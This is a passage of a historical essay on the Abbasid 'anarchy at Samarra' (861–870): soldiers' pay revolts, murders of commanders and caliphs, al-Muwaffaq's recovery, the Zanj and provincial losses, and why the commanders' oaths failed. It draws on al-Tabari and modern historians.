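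Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir, the governor of Baghdad, fought for al-Musta'in and spent 330,000 dinars on walls, trenches and shelters for his cavalry. He also broke bridges and flooded farmland west of the city to keep the Turks from coming that way. The army from Samarra looted the villages to the north, whose people fled, leaving their harvest behind. By the time Muhammad, Wasif and Bugha the Younger pressed al-Musta'in into abdicating in January 866, both armies had wrecked some of the land whose taxes were supposed to pay them.

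Al-Mu'tazz refused to pay the army he had defeated. In September 866 its soldiers gathered at Muhammad's door in Baghdad to ask for their allotments. Muhammad had already written to al-Mu'tazz about their pay, and the caliph had replied that Muhammad should pay any men he had recruited for himself, adding, "If you recruited them for us, we have no need of them." Muhammad found two thousand dinars, which quietened the soldiers for a day. Then they camped at the city gates with banners and drums, and on the Friday they marched to the main mosque to stop the prayer leader from naming al-Mu'tazz in the prayers. Muhammad burned the bridges to keep the rioters apart and set fire to the shops beside one bridge, destroying a great deal of the merchants' stock.

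A soldier named 'Abdan b. al-Muwaffaq had spent about thirty dinars on food for the protesters. When Muhammad's officers questioned him, he insisted that he was only one of the Shakiriyya asking for his bread, and that he was not anyone's agent or leader. They had him flogged and tied alive to the bridge, and he died a few days later.

### Wasif, and his son Salih

Soldiers in Samarra made the same demand the next year. On 29 October 867 Turks and soldiers from Farghana and Ushrusana rioted for four months' pay. The commanders Wasif, Bugha the Younger and Sima went out to them with about a hundred followers. Wasif asked what they wanted, and they said their allotments. "Take dust," he told them. "Do we have any money?" Bugha was more careful and offered to ask the caliph. He and Sima left, and Wasif stayed with the crowd. One man struck him twice with a sword and another stabbed him. An officer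 carried him into a house nearby. When Bugha was slow to return, the soldiers began to suspect he was gathering men against them. They dragged Wasif out, killed him with axes and put his head on a pole used for stirring bread ovens.

The treasury may have been as empty as Wasif claimed, but he was badly placed to say so because he had amassed a fortune himself. In 866, when he was in disgrace after the civil war, his sister dug up a million dinars at his palace, twice what al-Musta'in had left in the state treasury. She gave the money to the prince al-Mu'ayyad, whom she had brought up, and he obtained a pardon for Wasif from al-Mu'tazz.

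Al-Mu'tazz gave Wasif's duties to Bugha the Younger, and had Bugha killed in 868. Wasif's son Salih then turned to the civilian officials for money. On 19 May 869 he confronted the vizier, Ahmad b. Isra'il, in front of the caliph. He said the Turks had not been paid and that Ahmad and his friends had carted off "all the money in the world". Ahmad called him the disobedient son of a disobedient father, and Salih fainted from anger. His followers at the door heard of it and burst in with drawn swords, and al-Mu'tazz retreated to his room. Salih took Ahmad and two other senior secretaries away in chains, although al-Mu'tazz begged him to spare Ahmad, who had brought the caliph up. All three signed promises to pay large sums in instalments.

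The total Salih got from them is unknown. Late that summer his agent questioned them again. Ahmad gave the agent a bond for 19,000 dinars. Al-Hasan b. Makhlad, who was also secretary to the caliph's mother, Qabiha, gave him one for a jewel worth about 30,000. Ahmad and the third secretary, Abu Nuh, died on 8 September after five hundred lashes each.

### Fifty thousand dinars

None of this came soon enough for the soldiers. That July they offered to kill Salih for al-Mu'tazz if he paid them. They wanted 50,000 dinars, according to al-Tabari. That was roughly one ordinary payday, since it would have paid five thousand men two dirhams a day for about two months. Al-Mu'tazz asked his mother, Qabiha, for the money. She answered that she had no cash, only some promissory notes, and that the Turks could have their pay if they waited for her to redeem the notes.

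The soldiers did not wait, and on 11 July 869 Salih, whom they had just offered to kill, came armed to the caliph's door with Bayakbak and Musa b. Bugha's brother Muhammad. Al-Mu'tazz sent word that he had taken medicine and was too weak to talk. Junior officers dragged him out and made him stand in the sun in the courtyard, where a witness saw him lifting one foot and then the other because the ground was hot. He gave up the caliphate to his cousin al-Muhtadi, a son of al-Wathiq, and died within days. In al-Tabari's account, his jailers kept food and water from him for three days and then sealed him in a plastered vault. Saliba suspects that the chroniclers made up such elaborate deaths, but nobody doubts that the men who deposed him also killed him.

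Afterwards an informer told Salih that Qabiha had hidden treasure, and Salih sent a jeweller and an officer to look for it. They found nothing until the informer took an axe, tapped the walls and found a passage behind one of them. It led to an underground room where baskets on shelves held about a million dinars. The room also held emeralds, large beads and rubies, measured by volume like grain. The jeweller put the value at two million dinars, though it is unclear whether this included the coins. Salih said that Qabiha had condemned her son to death for a miserable 50,000 dinars when she had all this in only one of her stores.

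The coins alone were twenty times what the soldiers had asked for. The jeweller's story is a little too good to be fully believed, and Salih had good reason to blame Qabiha, since he had stood at the caliph's door himself. But she was certainly rich. On 23 August half a million dinars of hers arrived from Baghdad, and the government went on selling her valuables for several months. If she had paid in July, al-Mu'tazz might have been rid of Salih. But he would have owed the soldiers another payment in September, and they would have known that his mother had the money.

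### Musa comes back for his share

By then officials were spending taxes before they were due. In Baghdad, Muhammad's brother 'Ubaydallah had demanded taxes on crops that were not yet ripe, and then left a third brother, Sulayman, to take over as governor with an empty treasury. Sulayman had brought soldiers from Khurasan under a commander named Muhammad b. Aws. The Baghdad troops wanted the bonus for al-Muhtadi's accession as well as their ordinary pay, and they drove Ibn Aws and his men out of the city. Ibn Aws lived by plundering villages to the east until Bayakbak put him in charge of the main road through the area, partly because the government had no other troops there.

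Musa b. Bugha was at Rayy, near modern Tehran, holding the frontier against rebels. In August 869 he demanded the land tax for the Muslim year that would begin in December, and al-Tabari heard that he raised 500,000 dirhams in a single day. The people of Rayy asked how he could tax a harvest they had not begun to sow. They offered to pay his soldiers whatever he thought they could bear if he stayed to protect them. He ignored them, because his men had heard about the money Salih was extracting in Samarra and wanted some of it. His officer Muflih had already abandoned Tabaristan, on the Caspian coast, to a rebel. Muflih explained that his soldiers had refused to stay and that he could do nothing without them. When al-Muhtadi sent envoys to stop Musa's march, the soldiers nearly attacked them, and Musa wrote back that he would not be safe from his own men if he tried to turn them back. The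 envoys had seen the soldiers for themselves, though the excuse was also convenient for Musa.

Musa entered Samarra on 19 December. Al-Muhtadi kept him waiting for an audience, and Musa's men feared that the caliph was stalling while Salih prepared an attack. They put al-Muhtadi on a horse and took him to another commander's palace. Musa swore to al-Muhtadi that they meant him no harm, but he swore by the grave of al-Mutawakkil, who had been murdered. A bystander thought that if Musa had really meant well, he would have sworn by the grave of a caliph who had not been murdered, such as al-Mu'tasim or al-Wathiq.

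Salih had about five thousand men on the morning of 20 December. That evening he ordered pay for the guards on duty and had someone count his troops. Only eight hundred were left, most of them his own freedmen and retainers. He said nothing for a while, then walked out and went into hiding.

Early in January al-Muhtadi showed the commanders a letter in Salih's handwriting and urged them to make peace. They concluded that he knew where Salih was, and they discussed deposing the caliph. Al-Tabari says that fear of disorder and lack of money had held them back, and that the arrival of the 17.5 million dirhams from Fars and al-Ahwaz on 4 January roused them to act. He does not say why they needed money first, but a new caliph would have had to pay another bonus.

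### Four days in January 870

Leaflets then appeared in the main mosque and the streets, with a request that Muslims pray for their just caliph and a false claim that his enemies were torturing him to make him abdicate. On Wednesday 11 January the rank and file in al-Karkh and al-Dur, the Turkish settlements north of the city, asked al-Muhtadi to send them one of his brothers, and he sent the eldest, Abu al-Qasim. The soldiers told him that they would give their lives to keep the caliph in office, and that they were poor and their pay was late. They complained that their commanders had taken so many estates that land-tax revenue had fallen, and that the commanders' bonuses, together with allotments for women and other people who did not belong on the register, had used up most of what was left. Abu al-Qasim told them to put their complaints in writing.

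Al-Muhtadi answered in his own hand. He wrote that he had taken only 15,000 dinars for himself and his household since his accession, that everything else had gone to the soldiers, and that he would look into the estates and bonuses. About 150 horsemen and 500 foot soldiers heard the letter on Thursday morning, outside a palace of the long-dead commander Ashnas that now served as their mosque. They then drew up their demands:

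- The caliph should decide all matters of rank himself, without interference from anyone.
- The army should go back to its organisation under al-Musta'in, with a chief over every nine men, a deputy over every fifty and a commander over every hundred.
- Women, supplements and bonuses should come off the pay register.
- No *mawla* should have a part in a tax farm.
- The treasury should pay the soldiers every two months.
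- The caliph should stop granting estates.
- He should be free to promote whomever he liked and raise their pay.

The soldiers promised to behead anyone who interfered with the caliph over these demands, and to kill Musa, Bayakbak, Muflih and the other leading commanders if anyone harmed him at all.

These were sensible proposals. The soldiers had noticed that tax money meant for their pay was disappearing before it reached them, and most of their requests would have returned money to the treasury or taken power from the men draining it. Al-Muhtadi had as much to gain as they did. He was hearing petitions, with the commanders standing before him in order of rank, when Abu al-Qasim brought him the letter. He read it, withdrew with Musa and told his vizier to write an approval. Abu al-Qasim warned that the soldiers would trust only the caliph's own handwriting, so al-Muhtadi crossed out the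 vizier's words and approved each article himself. Musa, Bayakbak and Muhammad b. Bugha each sent a man along to make his excuses.

By noon the crowd had grown to about a thousand horsemen and three thousand foot soldiers. They heard that the caliph had granted everything, and after a long discussion they wrote again. They now wanted five documents from him, which would cover the estates, the register and the organisation of the army, and demote certain palace gatekeepers to a lower grade of guard. They asked him to put one of his brothers over the army, or anyone else who was not a *mawla*, and to make Salih and Musa account for their wealth. In a letter to the commanders, they demanded that Salih come out of hiding, since he had promised them six months' pay before he disappeared.

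Al-Muhtadi sent the five documents that evening. Musa and his colleagues wrote that they and the soldiers were brothers and cousins, and that they would never obstruct the caliph. They had also posted five hundred horsemen on the way to al-Karkh. The soldiers said it was late and they would answer in the morning.

On Friday the soldiers could not agree on what to demand. Abu al-Qasim read out the caliph's letter and waited until four in the afternoon while they argued. Some wanted their arrears in full. Others would accept nothing until the caliph's brothers took charge of al-Karkh, al-Dur and Samarra, because they did not want any *mawla* over them. The smallest group wanted Salih back. Al-Muhtadi then put Muhammad b. Bugha in command of the army, the opposite of what the second group had asked for. He sent him out to the soldiers with a safe-conduct for Salih.

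The terms the soldiers finally accepted had little in common with Thursday's. Musa would have the rank his father, Bugha the Elder, had held, and Salih the rank of his father, Wasif. Bayakbak would get his old rank back, and the army would stay under its present commanders until Salih appeared. The soldiers would still get their pay on time. Al-Tabari does not mention the estates, the register or the tax farms in these terms. In effect, the men who had set out to free the caliph from their commanders had settled for restoring two great military families. They began quarrelling about whether they were satisfied before they had walked a hundred yards.

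The next morning Salih's relatives and freedmen called the men to arms, and Musa rode out with four thousand horsemen. Most of the officers who had demanded Salih's return in al-Karkh were now riding with Musa. Someone who later looked into the matter concluded that most of Musa's force sympathised with Salih, but they obeyed Musa. Al-Karkh and al-Dur were quiet. Musa's side announced that any follower of Salih who did not report to the palace by Sunday would lose his place on the pay register, his house and his freedom.

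Gordon reads the rising as collective action by enslaved and freed men. He thinks the ties they had formed through slavery were strong enough for them to act as a group and turn their resentment on commanders who had risen to wealth and power. He compares them with slaves in ancient Rome and the American South, though the soldiers of Samarra, unlike nearly all other slaves, were armed. The events of Wednesday and Thursday support his reading. The men had their own meeting place and a secretary, they wrote to the Maghariba for support, and they asked for general rules, not only cash.

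It is harder to say how much slavery had to do with the revolt. The men wrote in the name of "the commanders, their deputies, and chiefs" of the three settlements, so junior officers probably took the lead, and any unpaid army might have made the same complaints. One possible exception is a clause in which al-Tabari has the soldiers ask that no *mawla* have a part in a tax farm. The later historian Ibn al-Athir has a wording that may mean that no *mawla* should count as part of his commander's property. If he is right, some of these soldiers were objecting to being owned, or to being treated as if they were. Waines finds neither version entirely satisfactory.

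Musa's men searched for Salih for two more weeks. On 28 January a slave boy went into a house in an alley to ask for water and heard someone say in Persian, "O commander, hide quickly." He told a ruffian named Ruzbah, one of Salih's freedmen, who came with three others and found Salih combing his beard. Salih begged to be let go. Ruzbah said he would lead him past the houses of his family and his officers, and would release him to them if even two came out to help. By Ruzbah's account, everyone they met joined in the abuse. One of Muflih's soldiers struck Salih from behind near the great mosque, and the escort cut off his head and took it to al-Muhtadi, who was at prayer. "Cover it up," he said, and went on praising God. The next day they carried the head round the city and proclaimed that this was the reward for killing one's master. When someone congratulated Bayakbak, he said he had played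 no part in it and that Salih had been his brother.

On 5 June the men of al-Karkh, al-Dur and Samarra were demanding their allotments again. Musa was away fighting a rebel and had managed to pay his own army for one month. Al-Muhtadi tried to set Bayakbak against Musa, then had Bayakbak killed, and Turkish soldiers killed the caliph himself before the end of June.

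## What was stable and what was not, 861–892

Whether the 860s count as unstable depends on what one expected to last: a caliph's reign, a commander's life, the army's power over the court, or the empire's control of its provinces. These did not all break down together, and the army's power over the court did not break down at all.

| Kind of stability | 833–861 | 861–870 | 870–892 |
|---|---|---|---|
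| Reigns of caliphs | Three caliphs in 28 years; officers killed the last | Four in eight and a half years; at least three died violently | One in 22 years |
| Lives of leading commanders | Ashnas died in office; Itakh died in prison | Seven of nine died violently | Musa b. Bugha kept his command until his death in 877 |
| The army's hold on the court | Growing | Turkish soldiers installed every new caliph | Intact, under an Abbasid prince |
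| Control of provinces | North Africa and Yemen largely gone; Khurasan under a family of governors | Tabaristan lost, Egypt slipping away, southern Iraq in revolt | Khurasan, Egypt and Syria lost; southern Iraq recovered |

The three caliphs before the anarchy reigned for an average of more than nine years each, and the four who followed al-Mutawakkil for a little over two. Waines counts five caliphs in a row who died by violence, but the number is four if al-Muntasir died of an ordinary illness. Al-Mu'tamid then reigned for twenty-two years and died a natural death. He spent nearly all of that time under his brother's control and some of it under guard, so a long reign is poor evidence of a strong caliph.

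Nine commanders had a large share of power between 861 and 870, if one includes Baghir. Bugha the Elder died ill and very old in 862, and Musa b. Bugha outlived the decade. The other seven died violently. Soldiers killed two of them, rival commanders or their men killed two more, and caliphs ordered the deaths of three, including Musa's brother Muhammad. The count probably makes the army look a little deadlier than it was, because chroniclers had more to write about generals who died violently than about those who avoided conflict.

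None of these deaths weakened the army's hold on power. Turkish soldiers put every caliph from al-Muntasir to al-Mu'tamid on the throne. The crowd that rose for al-Mu'tazz in 862 failed to unseat al-Musta'in, and the Baghdad garrison lost the civil war of 865 even with Wasif and Bugha the Younger on its side. When a commander died, another Turk took over his duties, often within days. The Turks were dominant but lacked cohesion, meaning the ability to settle disputes among themselves without killing. For nine years this lack of cohesion got commanders killed, but the army kept its position because nobody else in Iraq had a force that could replace it.

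The publisher's description of *The History of al-Ṭabarī Vol. 35*, which Saliba translated, goes further and says the generals founded a dynasty parallel to that of the caliphs. That is true only of Bugha the Elder's family. His son Musa inherited his position, and Musa's three sons became senior officers. Wasif's family lost its power when Salih died.

The empire's hold on its provinces had been weakening for a century. Spain had broken away in 756, and North Africa was independent in practice. Hugh Kennedy (2004), in *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire*, thinks effective Abbasid rule in Yemen probably ended around 847. The empire lost territory much faster after 861, but several of the largest losses came after 870, when the killing in the palace had stopped.

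### The settlement of 870

Turkish soldiers overthrew and killed al-Muhtadi in June 870. The new caliph, al-Mu'tamid, was a son of al-Mutawakkil, about twenty-eight years old. He had no political experience and no following, but his brother Abu Ahmad had both. Abu Ahmad had just turned eighteen in 861 when, on his way to the privy, he ran into his father's assassins. In 865 he commanded the army that Samarra sent against Baghdad, and he negotiated the surrender that made his brother al-Mu'tazz caliph of the whole empire. Al-Mu'tazz received him with honour but six months later imprisoned him and their brother al-Mu'ayyad, who soon died in prison. Abu Ahmad survived because the Turkish soldiers protected him. Al-Mu'tazz banished him to Basra, then let him live in Baghdad. When al-Mu'tazz fell in 869, people and troops in Baghdad wanted Abu Ahmad as caliph, but he swore allegiance to al-Muhtadi.

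Few Abbasids had a career like Abu Ahmad's. Kennedy points out that from al-Ma'mun's reign the caliphs stopped appointing their relatives as provincial governors, and that after al-Mu'tasim no member of the family led the war against the Byzantines. With the one notable exception of Abu Ahmad, most princes lived inside the palaces of Samarra and Baghdad until someone put them on the throne.

Abu Ahmad was in Mecca when al-Muhtadi died, and he hurried north. He and Musa b. Bugha then took over the government together. According to the slave 'Ath'ath, Musa was one of the two men who finished off al-Mutawakkil, so Abu Ahmad's closest partner was probably one of his father's killers. Nothing suggests that Abu Ahmad ever tried to punish him for it.

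Al-Mu'tamid could choose his own vizier until 877, but he had little other power. In 871, after rebels sacked Basra, he made his brother Abu Ahmad governor of most of the land the caliphs still controlled, and Abu Ahmad took a caliph-style title, al-Muwaffaq. In 875 al-Mu'tamid nominally divided the empire between two heirs. His young son al-Mufawwad, who was first in line, received the west, and al-Muwaffaq, who was second, received the east. But al-Muwaffaq's ally Musa was the boy's deputy, so al-Muwaffaq had a large say in both halves.

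Al-Muwaffaq commanded the army and, through his secretaries, ran the offices that collected the taxes, so the soldiers took orders from the man who raised the money for their pay. He also seems to have disbanded the units that had competed with the Turks for money, since the Maghariba and the Farghana troops no longer appear in the record after about 870. Kennedy describes the following years as a period of retrenchment, in which the government reduced the army and balanced its budget again, although it had lost many of its provinces.

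### Why the killing stopped

Exhaustion is the easiest explanation to believe and the hardest to test. The soldiers were certainly tired and poor in 870, but they had been just as tired in 866, after a year of civil war, and Wasif was still killed the following year.

The deaths of Musa's rivals must have helped, because by the end of June 870 he had no equal left among the commanders, which made a fight at the top unlikely that summer. But earlier deaths had brought calm only briefly. Salih and Bayakbak were powerful enough to depose a caliph about a year after Bugha the Younger died. Musa's death in 877 left the most powerful command in the army vacant, but no new round of killings at court followed.

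A common enemy did not stop the killing at first either. The Zanj, the rebels who later sacked Basra, rose in September 869. Three months later Musa's army, which had left a threatened frontier to hunt down Salih, entered Samarra. From 871 the danger was much closer, and war may have done more to keep the peace at court, because it kept the commanders away from the palace and gave al-Muwaffaq a good reason to claim whatever revenue there was.

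The best of the four explanations is that there was an Abbasid whom the soldiers would follow. In January 870 the rank and file asked for the army to be put under a brother of the caliph, or at least somebody who was not a *mawla*. Al-Muhtadi promised to choose such a man in a letter that al-Tabari quotes, but the army stayed under its existing commanders. Al-Muwaffaq closely fitted the soldiers' description, though he came from a different branch of the family.

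Abbasid birth alone was not enough, since al-Muhtadi had it too, and Turkish soldiers killed him five months after the soldiers had promised to die for him. Al-Muwaffaq had also led these troops to victory in a war, and he had Musa's support. He had less need than al-Muhtadi to set one commander against another, because he already held the power that al-Muhtadi had been trying to recover. Waines attributes the end of the anarchy to the Turkish leaders' feeling more secure in their position. The two explanations fit together, since al-Muwaffaq made them secure. Luck also played a large part. If al-Mu'tazz had killed both of the brothers he imprisoned, it is hard to see which other prince could have done what al-Muwaffaq did.

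The commanders and their allies still quarrelled. *The 'Abbasid Recovery* (1987), Philip Fields's translation of the next part of al-Tabari's chronicle, records under 879–80 that Musa's son Ahmad gave a district in northern Mesopotamia to Musa b. Utamish, presumably a son of the vizier whom soldiers had killed in 863. An officer, Ishaq b. Kundajiq, resented the appointment, left Ahmad's camp and went off to plunder the Kurds. Within three years he was governor of Mosul and carrying out al-Muwaffaq's orders, whereas in the 860s a grievance like his could easily have ended in a murder.

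### The Zanj

The decade of anarchy at Samarra harmed the government mostly in other places. In the salt flats of southern Iraq, gangs of black slaves scraped away the salt crust so that landowners could farm the soil beneath. The slaves were called Zanj, an Arabic name for black people from East Africa. 'Ali b. Muhammad, who claimed descent from the Prophet's family, persuaded them to revolt, and free men joined them. The rebels took the port of al-Ubulla and the town of al-Ahwaz in 870, Basra in 871 and Wasit in 878. Tens of thousands of people died. Michael Bonner's *The waning of empire, 861–945* (2010) calls it the greatest slave rebellion in the history of Islam. Al-Tabari at first calls 'Ali simply the leader of the Zanj, but usually calls him "the abominable one" after a battle outside Basra known as the Day of the Barges.

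For ten years the government did little more than contain them. Around 880 the caliph's commander in al-Ahwaz, Aghartmish, was fighting the Zanj general 'Ali b. Aban with mixed success. 'Ali's leader sent him most of the rebel army, and Aghartmish, badly outnumbered, agreed to a truce. 'Ali used the truce to raid the surrounding country and sent the plunder to his leader. In a battle before the truce, his men had captured an officer named Matar, who begged for his life. 'Ali said he would have spared Matar if Matar had spared a Zanj prisoner called Ja'farawayh, and beheaded him himself.

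Al-Muwaffaq could turn his full strength on the Zanj only after he had dealt with an invasion from the east. In 879 he gave the command to his son Abu al-'Abbas, and he joined him the next year. They built a town near Mukhtara, the rebel capital, and cut Mukhtara off from the sea. According to Fields, al-Muwaffaq offered deserters safety, robes of honour, pay and a place in his army, then paraded them in front of their former comrades. His men set fire to the rebels' bridges and boats with naphtha. One report gives him fifty thousand men and four hundred vessels against three hundred thousand rebels. Fields suspects exaggeration, and the rebel figure is very hard to believe. Al-Muwaffaq's troops fought their way into Mukhtara, and 'Ali b. Muhammad died in the last battle, in August 883.

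### The Saffarids and Ahmad ibn Tulun

The invader from the east was Ya'qub b. al-Layth, a former coppersmith (*al-Saffar*, hence his family's name, the Saffarids). He had made himself master of Sistan, on the border of modern Iran and Afghanistan, while the commanders at Samarra were fighting one another. In 873 he drove the Tahirids, the family that also governed Baghdad, out of Khurasan. He took Fars in 875. The court tried to satisfy him with the governorship of the whole east, but he still marched on Baghdad. On 8 April 876 al-Muwaffaq and Musa beat him at Dayr al-'Aqul, about fifty miles downstream from the city.

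The victory saved Iraq but did not win back the east. Ya'qub's brother 'Amr inherited most of his conquests in 879, and the court recognised him as governor in return for a yearly payment. That autumn, by al-Tabari's account, 'Amr chose 'Ubaydallah b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir as his deputy to keep order in the caliph's own cities, Baghdad and Samarra, and sent him a bar of gold. 'Ubaydallah had once governed Baghdad himself, and he belonged to the Tahirid family, which Ya'qub had ruined.

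The caliphate lost control of Egypt more quietly. Ahmad ibn Tulun, the son of a Turkish slave soldier, arrived as governor in 868. Within a few years he had thrown out the caliph's tax official, taken over the revenue and used it to buy an army of his own. In 875–76 he sent 2.2 million dinars to al-Mu'tamid and only 1.2 million to al-Muwaffaq, who needed the money for the Zanj war. Al-Muwaffaq sent Musa to replace him. Musa got as far as Raqqa, on the Euphrates, waited ten months without enough money or supplies, and went home when his soldiers mutinied. Ibn Tulun then occupied Syria. So even under al-Muwaffaq, unpaid soldiers could stop a campaign, although this time they did not kill any senior figures.

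Late in 882 al-Mu'tamid slipped away from Samarra with a small escort to join Ibn Tulun in Damascus. Ishaq b. Kundajiq intercepted the caliph and sent him back, and al-Muwaffaq kept him under guard for about a year. Ibn Tulun gathered a council of jurists who declared al-Muwaffaq a usurper, and he and al-Muwaffaq had each other cursed from the pulpits. Although the caliph was powerless, both men still thought controlling him was worth a great deal of trouble.

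### What the government lost in revenue

A revenue list that Kennedy uses, supposedly from the reign of Harun al-Rashid (786–809), gives some idea of the cost. It puts annual revenue at 28 million dirhams from Khurasan and 1.92 million dinars from Egypt. In 879 'Amr promised one million dirhams a year for Khurasan and several other provinces, though a later agreement raised the figure to ten million. In 886 Ibn Tulun's son promised 300,000 dinars a year for Egypt and Syria together, less than a sixth of the list's figure for Egypt alone. The list may well be inaccurate, but only a very large error could explain the whole difference.

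Even in good times, though, the caliphs had lived mainly on southern Iraq and neighbouring al-Ahwaz. On the same list these yielded about 164 million dirhams, nearly four times as much as Egypt. The yield of districts in the Sawad, the irrigated plain of Iraq, typically dropped by 85 to 97 per cent between a later list, compiled at some point from 845 to 873, and another of 915. The canals needed constant repair and some security, and where either was lacking, villages ran dry or salt ruined the soil. Campopiano (2012) describes archaeological data from the Diyala region, north-east of Baghdad, in which the area of tilled land also shrinks, particularly in the second half of the ninth century.

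### How much of the decline the anarchy caused

Kennedy attributes the collapse of Iraq's revenue only partly to the anarchy at Samarra. The armies of 865 flooded and looted farmland around Baghdad, and the Zanj war lasted fourteen years in the south, but he thinks Iraq's farming may have begun to decline as early as the seventh century, recovered for a time, and then suffered again in the civil war after Harun's death. He also thinks the caliphs' military reforms played a large part. The new soldiers had no income except their pay, and the government could neither cut that pay nor borrow to cover a bad year, so any shortage of money soon became a political crisis. In his chapter on the later period, *The late ʿAbbāsid pattern, 945–1050* (2010), he treats the collapse of revenue as the most fundamental change.

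His other main cause, conversion to Islam in the provinces, had little to do with the palace. As more people converted, local Muslim families emerged who could govern without the caliph. In 859–60 al-Mutawakkil granted Derbent, on the Caspian, to Muhammad b. Khalid, whose family had long provided governors for the region. Muhammad still came to fight for al-Musta'in in 865, but later generations of his family stopped coming to court, took an old Iranian royal title and claimed descent from a Persian hero instead of their Arab tribe. The anarchy gave such families a chance to grow independent, but al-Mutawakkil had made the grant before it began.

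Bonner gives events at court more prominence. He opens his account of the empire's waning on the night of al-Mutawakkil's murder, and he holds that al-Muwaffaq's decisive leadership saved the caliphate from destruction more than once. If one capable leader could make that much difference after 870, nine years without one must have done real harm. Kennedy's argument implies that a peaceful decade at Samarra would only have postponed the collapse. The two differ mostly in emphasis, since Kennedy also dates the first great financial crisis to the anarchy, and Bonner's praise of al-Muwaffaq is compatible with deeper causes of the collapse.

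The anarchy contributed more to some provincial losses than to others. The caliphs had lost Yemen before 861. The notables of the Caspian coast brought in a rival dynasty in 864 because they hated their Tahirid governors, and Musa's officers later abandoned the territory they had won back there. Ya'qub and Ibn Tulun owed much more to the anarchy, because a government that changed caliphs every two years could not stop them while they were still weak. The anarchy probably helped the Zanj too. Slaves in the salt flats had reasons to revolt under any caliph, but they would probably not have held out for fourteen years against the army of 850.

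### Who recovered

Al-Muwaffaq won the wars, but his success did more for the dynasty than for the caliph, al-Mu'tamid, who remained a figurehead. According to Fields, the treasury was often empty, and officials refilled it with punitive taxes on wealthy men.

The soldiers also continued to influence the succession. In 889 al-Muwaffaq imprisoned his son Abu al-'Abbas, for reasons that remain unclear. In May 891 al-Muwaffaq returned to Baghdad, dying and crippled by gout. The vizier, Isma'il b. Bulbul, brought al-Mu'tamid and al-Mufawwad into the city, hoping to keep Abu al-'Abbas out of power. But the troops and the townspeople wanted Abu al-'Abbas, and he was soon free. Al-Muwaffaq died on 2 June, and his son took over all his offices two days later. In the spring of 892 al-Mufawwad lost his place as heir, and when al-Mu'tamid died that October, Abu al-'Abbas became the caliph al-Mu'tadid.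 He ruled from Baghdad, and Samarra was no longer the capital.

Al-Mu'tadid was the first caliph in thirty years to control the army, and the strongest since al-Mutawakkil. Kennedy notes that he and his successor reportedly ran small budget surpluses. The restoration was real but fragile, because the soldiers still lived entirely on their pay, the government still could not borrow, and the men obeyed al-Mu'tadid largely because he had led them in the field. Under the arrangement his father had made, the caliphs still depended on soldiers, and it worked as long as the family could produce another general.

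In 908 a leading official, Ibn al-Furat, reportedly advised the vizier not to choose a caliph who knew one person's house, another's fortune and another's gardens, and the vizier put a boy, al-Muqtadir, on the throne. The commanders of 862 had reasoned similarly when they chose al-Musta'in. Under al-Muqtadir, spending ran out of control, especially on the army's wages, and by the time he died in 932 the caliph's power hardly reached beyond Baghdad. A general named Ibn Ra'iq took what was left of that power in 935. Ten years later the Buyids, a family of soldiers from the mountains south of the Caspian, occupied the city and governed Iraq themselves, keeping the Abbasids as caliphs.

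## Why the commanders could not hold together

Commanders can hold together without being friends. Al-Muwaffaq's officers quarrelled over districts and money in the 870s, but most of them survived. The commanders of the 860s had at least as much to gain from getting along, since each could have lived comfortably on his estates if the others had let him. They tried to keep the peace by swearing oaths, marrying their children to one another and obtaining written pardons, and the Turks once agreed to stand guard alongside their rivals. Most of these arrangements broke down within a year or two, and some within weeks.

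The commanders had a commitment problem: it is hard to make a promise believable when the person making it will later gain by breaking it. Suppose two commanders agree to share the revenue of Iraq, and both mean it. A year later one of them gains a governorship and can pay another thousand soldiers. He could now take the other's share, and perhaps his life, at little risk. The other man can foresee this from the start, so he has a reason to strike first, and his partner can foresee that too. This can end badly even if neither man is treacherous, as long as each suspects that the other might be. A promise is easier to believe if a third person will punish whoever breaks it, or if the man who makes it would lose something valuable by breaking it.

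### Oaths

When the soldiers at Samarra made al-Mu'tazz caliph early in 865, the notables swore a long oath, which al-Tabari copied into his chronicle. They declared that they swore freely and without secret intentions. Anyone who broke the oath would lose his property, his slaves and his wives, as under al-Muntasir's oath in 861. The new oath also barred the oath-breaker from using any legal trick to recover his property, and dissolved any marriage he made in the next thirty years.

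These penalties were harsh, but a judge would have needed soldiers to free a general's slaves and dissolve his marriages, and the soldiers followed the generals. The penalties therefore threatened only the losing side in practice.

The notables had also sworn allegiance to al-Musta'in, who was still alive in Baghdad. Abu Ahmad, an elderly son of Harun al-Rashid (not the later al-Muwaffaq), therefore refused to swear to al-Mu'tazz. When he pointed out that al-Mu'tazz had once given up his own claim to the caliphate, al-Mu'tazz said he had done so in fear of the sword. Abu Ahmad answered that nobody had told them so at the time, that they had sworn to al-Musta'in, and that al-Mu'tazz now wanted them to divorce their wives and lose their possessions. Al-Mu'tazz let him go home. Abu Ahmad's objection was sound, because a man who had sworn to two rival caliphs would incur the same penalties whichever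 of them he obeyed.

Others took the matter more lightly. Sulayman b. Yasar accepted the bureau of estates from al-Mu'tazz, spent the day issuing orders and slipped away to Baghdad after dark. Al-Mu'tazz also wrote to Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir, the governor of Baghdad, giving him reasons why he could change sides without breaking faith with al-Musta'in. Unfortunately, al-Tabari left these reasons out for fear of being long-winded. They would have shown how an educated man could justify abandoning such an oath.

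The people who swore the oath promised to accept al-Mu'ayyad as the next caliph, but al-Mu'tazz promised nothing in return, and in July 866 he removed al-Mu'ayyad from the succession.

In December 869, Musa b. Bugha's men carried the caliph al-Muhtadi off to another commander's palace and had him vow not to side with Salih b. Wasif against them, and not to hold intentions that differed from his behaviour. They then renewed their allegiance to him, according to al-Tabari's *History*. About two weeks later they suspected that he knew where Salih was hiding and wanted another oath. Al-Muhtadi agreed, but only if he could swear it the next day at Friday prayers, before the judges and the men of the Prophet's clan. A vow about hidden intentions was nearly useless to Musa, since a caliph planning to betray him would have sworn it just as readily.

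Oaths did work when they had to hold for only a short time. In June 862 the officers swore to accept whomever three commanders chose, and by that evening they had a caliph. Oaths were much less useful for controlling what armed men did three years later, when their interests had changed.

### A shared murder

Men who have committed a serious crime together have a reason to stay together, because none of them can safely denounce the others and they all have the same enemies. The killers of al-Mutawakkil kept his sons from the throne in 862 because they feared revenge. But less than three years later, the Turks at Samarra made one of those sons, al-Mu'tazz, caliph. By then they were more afraid of Wasif and Bugha the Younger, who had gone to Baghdad with al-Musta'in.

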